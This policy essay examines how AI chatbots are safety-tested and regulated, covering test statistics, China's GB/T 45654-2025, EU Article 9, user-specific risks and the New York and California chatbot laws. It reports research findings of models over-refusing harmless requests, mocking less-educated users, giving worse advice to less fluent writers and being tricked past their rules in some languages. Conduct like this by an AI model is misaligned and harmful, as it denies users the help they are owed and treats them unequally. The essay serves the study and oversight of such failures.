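Large tests often provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would, because testers write many versions of one question, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others too. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300,000 questions provide as much evidence as about 88,000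 unrelated ones.

Testers also have to judge the answers. Reading 300,000 at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, so testers often use other AI models as judges. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the same answers. The models' verdicts on refusals agreed closely, but one model classified 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to harmful requests as harmful, and the other classified 1.12%. Even if a system were perfectly safe, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would report about 300 failures in 300,000 tests.

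Artificial questions weaken safety tests as they do bias tests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with 9,089 real messages, and found that the test questions were more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the tests may still resemble real attacks. But finding no failures under attack puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary conversation unless someone can show that the two are related. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra document, OpenAI added a similar caution that finding no failures in tests of the model's own conduct does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

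For the rarest harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging their question sets and look for other evidence. Skilled attackers can provide some. If a team could break into nine out of ten unsafe systems but only one out of ten safe ones, its failure to break into a system would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 questions that draw no harmful answer, in a test for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Those success rates are invented, and developers almost never publish real ones. *Estimating Tail Risks* combines methods for steering a model's output with statistics for rare events, which lets testers estimate a low failure rate from fewer samples.

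Evidence becomes plentiful after release. An operator that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches 300,000 in four or five minutes, although it still has to recognise the harmful ones.

### China's pass marks

China has a national standard with fixed scores, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. A catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists it as recommended, not mandatory. But the English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states that the standard supports official filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion. Companies that need to register may therefore have little choice but to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it.

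The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics, violence and other prohibited content. Nine concern discrimination, with separate entries for age, gender, occupation and health. The remaining 14 range from copyright violations and invasions of privacy to badly inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Companies build banks of questions, update them at least monthly, and draw random samples from them:

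| What the test measures | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

For the test of safe answers, people judge one sample of 1,000 and software judges another, and both samples must reach 90%. That mark is in the main text of the standard, but the marks for refusals appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

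The test questions are about risky subjects, and the test uses the model's raw output, before any filter has checked it. A 90% pass mark therefore doesn't mean that one answer in ten may harm a user, and a good score doesn't show that the filters work.

A model can pass overall while failing every question on one risk. If a company spreads 1,000 questions evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A model that fails every question on age discrimination can still score 96.8%, and one that fails every question on discrimination by age, gender and health can still pass with 90.3%. The standard sets no minimum score for any single risk. It requires the question bank to contain at least 50 questions on each politics and discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others, but these minimums don't apply to the sample drawn from the bank.

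The cap on wrongful refusals has the same weakness. It stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The bank of harmless questions must include at least 20 about age, but 20 questions are only 4% of a bank of 500. A model that refused every harmless question about age and answered all the others would probably pass.

The standard also enforces political censorship. Its first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", including content that harms the national image. A model can't simply refuse to discuss these subjects, because the questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The questions it should refuse must cover politics and discrimination, but need not cover threats to health or privacy. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that such standards reflect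 the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also expresses doubt about how far companies will follow them in the rush to develop new models. Another country could use the same method with a different list of risks, but the method works equally well for enforcing censorship or safety.

### Europe's acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent of the 90% mark. Its Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it doesn't cover most general chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, companies must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". They must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and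 that suit its purpose.

Article 9 applies this requirement to each hazard as well as to the system as a whole. A company that sells résumé-scoring software therefore can't use a good record on privacy to make up for discrimination against older applicants, as it could if the risks were averaged. The company must also consider whether the software is likely to harm people under 18 and other vulnerable groups.

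Article 9 doesn't say what makes a risk acceptable. One supplier might accept a five-point gap between the scores of equally qualified older and younger applicants, while another accepts only one point, and neither would know whether a regulator agreed. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the original proposal unworkable. It argued for weighing costs against benefits, asking what is reasonable, and having regulators give guidance. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also sees a need for more guidance and discusses the role of harmonised standards, detailed technical rules that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Those standards could bring numerical limits back into European law.

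### A fixed score or a judgement

With a fixed score, a small developer can find out before launch whether its system passes, and an official can't easily favour one company over another. If an official judges each system individually instead, they can consider how serious a failure is and what the system is for, but the developer may need a lawyer to predict the result.

Even with a fixed pass mark, whether a model passes depends partly on luck. A model that answers 89% of a very large bank of test prompts safely has about a one in six chance of scoring at least 90% on a random sample of 1,000. If the developer can run the test five times with fresh samples, the chance of passing at least once is about 60%. A rule should therefore limit the number of attempts or count all of them.

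The form of the test can matter more than the pass mark. Without the website instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of long conversations on the subject, with a margin of error of 14 points. If the law set a 90% pass mark, the model without instructions would pass the first test and fail the second. With the instructions, the figures rose to 100% and 94%. The long conversations are a harder test because one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure, but people in distress do have long conversations.

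Companies can game both kinds of rule. Under a fixed score, they can train the model on questions similar to those in the test. Where the law leaves the threshold to their judgement, they can choose a lenient one, although Article 9 makes them define it before testing, so they can't loosen it after a bad result.

Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI introduced harder safety tests because recent models were scoring near the maximum on its older ones. It built the new tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that scores in its earlier safety documents are generally not comparable with its latest scores. If a statute had set a 90% pass mark on the old tests, nearly every new model from a leading developer would now pass. China's monthly updates keep the questions current, but 90% may be harder to reach in April than in March. Exam boards deal with a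 similar problem by comparing old and new papers. A regulator could likewise run a few older models on each new set of questions and adjust the pass mark if their scores changed.

The two approaches can also be combined. A legislature could list the harms that need separate marks, and a regulator could set the numbers and revise them. But separate marks need much larger tests. Suppose a model is 95% safe on each of the 31 Chinese risks and must score at least 90% on every one. With 32 questions per risk, the model would fail at least one risk by chance about nine times in ten. With 300 questions per risk, that chance falls below 1%, but the test grows to 9,300 questions. Setting separate marks only for the most serious harms, and for any discrimination that the law specifically targets, would keep the test smaller.

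Even a developer that meets the strictest pass mark should describe the result honestly. A regulator might allow no failures in 3,000 attempts to obtain sexual images of children. A developer that passed could not truthfully advertise its system as 100% safe, but it could publish the limit that the test supports, as Kaur recommends. Here, the failure rate under attacks like those in the test is probably below 1 in 1,000.

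## Testing the system for each group of users

A healthy woman asks a chatbot whether she can safely fast until the next evening. The chatbot replies that fasting for a day doesn't harm most people if they drink enough water, which is reasonable advice for her. A man who takes insulin for diabetes asks the same question and gets the same reply. If he fasts without changing his dose, his blood sugar can fall so low that he loses consciousness.

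An average score can hide a danger to a small group of users because most of the people counted are outside that group, just as it can hide a total failure on one type of risk. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a chatbot about fasting take insulin or a similar medicine. If the reply endangers all of them but is safe for 99.9% of everyone else, the chatbot still scores 97.9%.

### Answers that are safe for most people

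User-specific safety is a model's ability to avoid answers that are safe to give most people but risky to give a particular user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) describes an early test of this ability, which paired 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, with 1,507 requests that were risky for those users. In one example, a user with depression asks how much of a sleeping pill is dangerous. On average, the 18 models tested refused only 18.6% of these requests. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused 30.5% of similar requests from people with no such risk.

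These scores are hard to interpret because the test counts only refusal as safe. A chatbot that told the man on insulin to speak to his doctor before fasting could fail, although most doctors would prefer that answer to a refusal. To pass, a chatbot must also refuse to explain how to light a fire to anyone with an arson conviction, which many people would consider unfair to someone who wants to go camping. All 18 models tested are now out of date.

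In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) scored how safe AI models' advice was instead of counting refusals. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro everyday questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without going to a gym. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary users, some of them highly vulnerable because they faced several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. Another AI model then scored every answer from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the scores for the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Part of this drop may be artificial, because the researchers told the judging model that it could take a point off for such users, and no human experts checked its scores.

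There is also evidence from real conversations. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, including 15,555 conversations about health. A judging model rated about one in five of these as high-risk. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could build a profile from what the user had revealed earlier, such as an ulcer or a recent operation. When given this profile, the model changed about one in four of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. Fitness advice, which had looked fairly safe, became one of the riskiest subjects.

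Age made little difference to the ratings without the profiles, but with them, conversations with users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk category as those with users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the illnesses and medicines that older users had mentioned, rather than to ChatGPT treating them differently. A regulator who compared age groups without looking at users' health would therefore have found almost no difference between them.

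These figures measure risk, and nobody knows how many users came to harm. The researchers borrowed their scoring rules from Kempermann and colleagues, so the judging model may again have been too strict about vulnerable users. Very few donors were older people. Early in the period, ChatGPT had no memory of past conversations, so it couldn't have used some of the information in the profiles. But newer models were not reliably safer. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria.

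Models differ widely in how well they notice a patient's circumstances. *WHBench* (2026) tests 22 models on women's health. All of them were good at recognising urgent cases, with pass rates from 88.7% to 100%, but pass rates for noticing reasons why a patient should not have a treatment ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%. Most of the models avoided biased language, but none passed more than 19.1% of the time on taking account of things like income and insurance, so a model can avoid biased language and still recommend a treatment the patient can't afford.

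### Worse answers for some writers

Some users get worse advice because of how they write. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took 208 questions from or about patients and changed details that should not affect treatment. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added typing errors or extra spaces, and made the language more dramatic or less certain. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised on each version. Models vary their answers anyway, so the researchers subtracted the variation they found when they simply repeated the original question. These are some of the remaining increases, in percentage points:

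| Change to the message | Advice on self-care at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.1 |

The effects were also unequal. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

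The models' overall accuracy on these questions did not change, even though they wrongly told more patients to stay at home. This can happen if other errors become rarer. Suppose 50 of 100 patients need a doctor. With tidy messages, a chatbot wrongly tells 5 of them to stay at home and needlessly tells 10 of the others to see a doctor. With untidy messages, it wrongly tells 10 to stay at home and needlessly tells 5 to see a doctor. It is right about 85 patients both times, but the untidy messages leave twice as many sick people without care. As with the scam tool, a regulator needs to see both error rates.

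In a further experiment with simulated conversations, the models' diagnoses did become less accurate overall, by about 7%. Gourabathina and colleagues used a small AI model to write the dramatic messages and classify the advice, which may have introduced errors. They also warn that their results show the models are unreliable, not that any particular change will always make advice worse. The models they tested are old, but the method is cheap enough for an operator to repeat on every new model.

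Models can also treat users differently depending on what they say about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short user biography. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Accuracy fell most for users with both. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, such as "them's some mighty big scientific words".

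Few people give a chatbot their biography, and the researchers admit that the biographies they used were caricatures. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) avoid this problem in a larger study, *Lost in Translation*, by starting from real requests for help with writing. They made 190,911 versions of these requests in more and less fluent English, and tested 34 models that anyone can download. The models copied weaknesses in vocabulary and style, though not spelling mistakes, and gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent requests. This matters a good deal to people who ask for help with a job application letter because their English is weak.

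Other users don't write in English. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A model graded the answers and might have been biased toward English, so the researchers translated some answers from English into Hindi and some from Hindi into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even though they were now in Hindi and the others were in English.

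Governments have also tested safety across languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI safety institutes and other public bodies, from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and France, tested two models in ten languages. They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, within about 10 to 15%. Defences against trickery were much weaker in some languages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the prompts meant to trick it.

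On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, so a developer can't assume that its English score is the best case. The institutes ran most tests only once, and both models are now old. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described the exercise as early as February 2025.

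The institutes also used an AI model as a judge, and its reliability varied by language. Its verdicts differed from people's on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Some answers in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili were gibberish, which harms nobody directly but is useless to the person asking. If testers count gibberish as safe, a model's safety score in a language can rise as its command of that language declines.

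### Disagreement about what is harmful

Testers also have to decide which answers are harmful, and people disagree about that. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After discarding the work of 19 careless raters, they had 104 opinions on every conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect.

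In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority view of these raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert found the conversation unsafe and the majority did not, while in 4% the reverse was true. The same chatbot could therefore pass a test judged by the public and fail one judged by experts. The dataset provides little evidence about older people's opinions, because only 27 of the 104 raters belonged to Generation X or an earlier generation, and the researchers did not separate people of 50 from people of 80.

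More raters can reduce the part of this disagreement that comes from chance. Suppose that 60% of the public would call a certain joke about dementia harmful. In a randomly chosen panel of three people, the majority would call it harmless 35% of the time, compared with only about 2% of the time in a panel of 104. But the larger panel only measures the split more accurately. The other 40% of the public would still think the joke is harmless, and more testing can't show that they are wrong.

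The make-up of the panel can also decide the result. If 80% of older people and 30% of younger people consider the joke harmful, 40 people object on a panel with 20 older and 80 younger members, and the joke passes. On a panel with 50 of each, 55 object and it fails. The first panel might match the population, while the second gives both age groups equal weight. Choosing between them is a value judgement about how much the opinion of the people in the joke should count.

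Disagreements about facts are different because an expert can settle them. If two raters disagree about whether ibuprofen is dangerous with a blood thinner, a pharmacist can tell them who is right. Some disagreements are simply mistakes, and Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate these from sincere differences of opinion. In the language tests, people sometimes changed their verdict when they reread the same prompt.

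Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the reader's country. Canadian testers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts that the institutes had intended as malicious no longer tested misuse. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for borderline cases, for example on whether a detailed description of a crime encourages it. Clear instructions make raters more consistent, but only because whoever wrote them has already decided the disputed cases. A regulator should therefore publish the instructions, along with each group's ratings, so that people who would have decided those cases differently can object.

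### Choosing which groups to test

Suppose a regulator wants separate results for 5 age bands, 2 sexes, 6 ethnic groups, 10 languages, and people with and without a disability. These combine into 1,200 groups. By the rule of three, about 300 tests without a failure are enough to show that a group's failure rate is below 1%. The developer would need 360,000 tests for a single task, such as answering questions about fasting, and 18 million for fifty tasks.

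As with separate pass marks for each risk, even a very good system would fail some of these tests by chance. If it failed an average of one in 1,000 tests for every group, about 310 of the 1,200 groups would still have at least one failure.

Testing one characteristic at a time requires far fewer tests. A balanced set of 3,000 tests contains 300 in each language and at least 500 for each age band, sex, ethnic group and disability status. But it can miss problems that affect only a combination of characteristics. If the system fails one time in ten for just one of the 1,200 groups, the 3,000 tests will miss the problem about 78% of the time. Combinations do matter, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues found when they described users with both little education and weak English.

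The 1,200 groups also leave out the people most at risk from advice about fasting. The man on insulin is in danger because of his medicine, but the regulator's list does not include insulin use, and adding it would double the number of groups. Testers would do better to start with what could make an answer dangerous, then test the system's answers for the people affected.

Severity and exposure together give a rough order of priority. In this invented example, exposure is the number of people in each group who ask about fasting in a year:

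| Group | People asking | Chance of harm | Cost of each harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $10,000 |
| People on insulin | 50,000 | 1 in 500 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| People with an eating disorder | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $2 million |

The smallest group comes first here and the largest comes last, so a developer that chose groups by size alone would spend its budget on the group that least needs the tests. The chance of harm is a guess before the tests, so the developer should update the table as results come in. Kempermann and colleagues likewise recommend prioritizing highly vulnerable people in high-stakes situations, partly because nobody can test every combination of user and question.

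Past complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody predicted, but they miss harms that people don't notice. Users may also leave without complaining if a chatbot mocks their English, so a group may make few complaints either because the system serves it well or because its members have stopped using it.

The groups themselves often know what testers should ask. A diabetes charity could point out that many Muslims with diabetes fast from dawn to sunset throughout Ramadan, so testers who ask only about a single day without food would miss a common and riskier case. Giving this advice takes time, and the developer should pay for it. One organisation can't speak for everyone with a condition, though, and if a group has no organisation, testers may have nobody to consult.

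With about 10,000 tests, a developer could test 33 groups properly. It might choose 25 by expected harm, five from complaints and advice, and three at random. It would include the random choices because every other method depends on somebody having already thought of the problem. The developer should publish the list of groups tested, since otherwise users will assume that the results apply to groups it never tested.

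### Adapting answers to the user

If the same answer is safe for one person and dangerous for another, one remedy is to give them different answers. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a way to do this without retraining the model. One program builds a profile from the user's request and earlier conversations. Another uses the profile to give the request a risk score from 0 to 100, then decides whether to allow it, allow it with precautions, refuse it but offer an alternative, or refuse it without one.

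Giving a model more information about the user seems to help. In *CASTLE* (2026), a test of safety for students, six models all gave safer answers on average when they had a profile of the student. The gain can be modest if users have to supply the information themselves. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, scores for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4. That was still about a point below the score from a judge that had no information about them.

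Models may also need training to use a profile properly. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,001 cases in which a filter must decide whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. Ibuprofen, for example, is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training. Among models trained on the same cases, those trained with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those trained without them.

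Such filters can also raise many false alarms. One version of the model Qwen3-14B, trained to check the patient's details step by step, caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7.2% of safe ones. A smaller model, trained with rewards for naming the right risks, caught 98.4% but wrongly flagged 40.1%. About half the safe cases were deliberately made to look risky, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. But the filters had complete medical profiles, which a chatbot rarely has.

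To build a profile, an operator has to collect and keep sensitive information, and the users who would benefit most are often those with the most to keep private. A leaked note about an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts could harm a user more than the bad advice it was supposed to prevent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control. These protections reduce the risk, but when a profile expires, the system may lose information it still needs, such as a penicillin allergy.

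Profiles can also lead to stereotyping. The biographies in the 2024 experiment told the models more about their users, and some users got worse answers and mockery as a result. A chatbot that knows a user is 75 might usefully warn her about medicines that interact, or it might assume that she can't follow a technical explanation. Stored details can also weaken protection. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that harmless memories sometimes lead a model to accept a harmful request.

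The system may also guess wrongly who the user is. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed every mention of gender from patients' messages, the models still guessed it, and the quality of their advice differed with the gender they guessed. Systems that estimate a user's age from conversation can make similar mistakes. People also ask on behalf of others. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations with ChatGPT were about a child or another dependent, compared with 1% of men's. If a woman asks about her father's insulin, a poorly designed system may record that she has diabetes herself.

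Suppose that 100,000 people ask about fasting and 2,000 of them take insulin. The system uses earlier conversations to identify the people who take insulin, and it flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 1,600 people correctly, miss 400, and flag 4,900 by mistake. If it refuses to answer everyone it flags, about three in four of those refusals will go to people who don't take insulin.

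For fasting, the chatbot could ask each user, "Do you take any medicine for diabetes?" The 4,900 people would lose a few seconds instead of an answer, and the 400 would no longer depend on a guess. Alternatively, it could add the same warning to every answer and collect no personal data, although people tend to skip warnings they see too often. Guessing from past conversations makes more sense when the danger is serious and the user is unlikely to answer a direct question honestly, as may happen with suicidal thoughts.

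An operator that adapts its answers should test them with a correct profile, a wrong profile and no profile. This triples the number of tests for each group, but testing only with correct profiles would not show how the system answers the 400 people it misses or the 4,900 it mistakes for someone else.

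## Choosing the kind of legal duty

Even if tests show that a chatbot endangers people who take insulin, its operator may do nothing unless the law gives it a reason to act. Lawmakers can choose from five kinds of duty. They can make an operator give people certain information (disclosure), take certain steps (a process duty), keep certain content out of the system's replies (an output prohibition), reach a stated score on a test (a performance standard), or pay for injuries its system causes (liability after harm).

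American states are trying most of these duties on chatbots. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) kept by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that these laws share a few concerns, such as telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and responding to crises, but differ a good deal in which products they cover and what they require.

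### What each duty demands

Imagine a homework chatbot for teenagers that occasionally gives dieting tips to a girl with an eating disorder.

A disclosure law might require the operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine, or to publish how it handles conversations about food. Gluck and Fryc (2026) note in *Common Chatbot Provisions* that bills differ on when the notice must appear and whether everyone or only minors must get it. A missing notice proves a breach, so parents can check compliance themselves. Ordinary software displays the notice, so the operator can comply every time even if the model is unreliable. But the operator can also comply without changing the dieting tips its chatbot gives. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces also showed that knowing an adviser is a machine doesn't always make people more careful.

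Under a process duty, the operator would have to look for this danger before release, test for it, take measures against it and keep records. Missing records prove a breach, and a record can also prove one if it shows a test that any competent tester would have called too small. An operator that does the work properly complies even if the girl still gets a dieting tip, so the duty allows for residual risk. The duty fails when an operator documents the work without doing it properly. For example, the operator might find 30 harmful answers to 300 questions about food, add one line to the chatbot's instructions, and file a long report without testing again. A drafter can prevent this by requiring a second test, with new questions, after the fix.

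An output prohibition would ban any reply from the chatbot that encourages disordered eating. One saved conversation can prove a breach without access to the company's files. But if no operator can prevent every such reply, officials can choose whom to sue. Operators may also block far more than the law forbids, such as all discussion of food, which would stop the chatbot from helping with a biology assignment on digestion.

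A performance standard might allow at most one harmful answer per 1,000 test questions about food. The test result shows whether the operator complied, and the standard explicitly permits some failures. China's national standard takes this approach. The approach fails when developers train on questions similar to those in the test, or when a good average hides a bad result on one subject.

Under liability after harm, the operator can run the chatbot as it likes but may have to pay if a user is injured. The user has to prove the injury and its cause, and often also that the operator was careless or the product defective. *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026) describes suits, including wrongful death claims, in which parents and former users accuse OpenAI of failing to prevent suicidal thoughts. EPIC and two other advocacy groups have published a model bill that treats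 chatbots as products, so that a company would be liable for an injury much as the maker of a charger is liable for a fire it causes.

Liability can encourage operators to take care without anyone deciding in advance what a chatbot may say. If a $2 million filter would prevent four injuries that cost $1 million each, an operator that expects to pay for all four will buy the filter. But if only one victim in four sues and wins, the filter saves the operator only $1 million, so the operator has no financial reason to buy it.

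### The first companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, combines three of these duties. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI. The operator may run the chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that injured people can also sue.

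New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, has similar aims to California's, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Both laws are easy to obey. An operator is clearly in breach if it has no suicide protocol, but a good protocol gives it a strong defence even if its chatbot sometimes says something terrible. Some legislators wanted more for that reason, and the two states took different approaches in autumn 2026.

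### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and the law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It bars operators from providing any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to users under 18, or to anyone whose age they have not properly checked (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026).

Four of the twelve features are hard to defend: outputs that promote or facilitate self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, that encourage secrecy or isolation, that are sexually explicit, or that put user engagement above safety. Seven more concern the relationship between chatbot and child. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the child, bring up the child's emotions unprompted,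 use old personal information, or deceive the child about being a machine. The twelfth lets the attorney general add similar features by regulation.

Despite its title, the law covers much more than companion chatbots. It applies to generative systems that converse in ordinary language and give "ongoing, adaptive responses", which would include most general chatbots. Customer service bots are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a shoe shop could lose the exemption if its chatbot also talks with a customer about her divorce.

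Read literally, the law also covers some harmless requests. A 16-year-old might ask a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln for a history assignment, and its replies would suggest that it is a real human being. If she asked which of her two opening paragraphs it preferred, its answer would be a personal opinion, which the law covers even when the user asks for it.

The law defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that produces one of these outputs "at any point" in an interaction. An operator could argue that a stray sentence is not a design feature, because nobody designed it. The attorney general could reply that "at any point" makes a single sentence enough. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum also sees this uncertainty.

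A great deal of money may depend on the answer. Suppose that a chatbot flatters the user in only one reply out of 10,000, and that 100,000 children each get 50 replies a day. Over a year, about 84% of the children will get at least one forbidden reply, and there will be 182,500 such replies in all. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define a single violation:

| What counts as one violation | Violations in a year | Maximum penalty |
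|---|---|---|
| Each forbidden reply | 182,500 | $4.6 billion |
| Each child who gets one | 84,000 | $2.1 billion |
| The flattery feature as a whole | 1 | $25,000 |

An attorney general is unlikely to seek billions over occasional flattery, and courts can set penalties below the maximum. The office could also use its rulemaking power to explain how it will count violations. Until then, an operator can't tell whether one flattering reply in 10,000 is a good result or grounds for a ruinous penalty. A court can also order the operator to give up profits and to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which may be a larger loss than the penalty.

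### California's reasonable measures

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, relies mostly on process duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the law replaces the parts of SB 243 on users known to be minors, which required little more than a notice, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. They expect the new law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, such as sustain a relationship, rather than on how a company markets it.

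The law, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires operators to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The assessment covers foreseeable physical or financial harm to children, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The operator must summarise its test results for each harm, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and justify relying on those alone if it did so. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. The law sets no pass mark, so two operators could get very different scores on the same benchmark and both comply. Independent audits are due by 2029, or by 2032 for operators with yearly revenue below $500 million.

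Operators that admit children must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing any of 14 things, many of which resemble New York's list:

| Subject | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Any flattery or sycophancy | "Excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context |
| Emotions | Suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions | Claiming that it is capable of emotion |
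| Relationship | Implying any personal or professional relationship | Simulating romance, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging emotional reliance |
| Opinions | Any personal opinion, even on request | No rule |
| What proves a breach | Possibly a single reply | A failure to take reasonable measures |

Other parts of the California law are firmer. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child's chatbot must keep long-term memory and push notifications off, and limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Strict rules make sense here because ordinary code can enforce a time limit without fail, whereas nobody can guarantee what a model will write. Drafters of other laws could likewise set strict rules for settings and require reasonable measures for replies.

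Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For the 84,000 children in the invented example, the operator would face a maximum of about $420 million if it had been negligent, and would owe nothing if it had taken reasonable measures. Children who suffer actual harm can sue for damages, which New York's new law doesn't provide for, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

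The word "reasonable" is the weak point, because a small operator can't know in advance whether a court will consider 500 test conversations enough, and a large one may write a careful justification for doing very little. New York's rule is harsher, but an outsider can test whether a chatbot complies. Brinsa argues that a regulator who reads a company's policy against flattering children learns little about what its chatbot said to a particular child.

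### Two conversations under both laws

Brinsa's two examples of how broadly New York's wording might apply come from the Future of Privacy Forum, whose analysis *Back in the Chat* compares the two states' laws.

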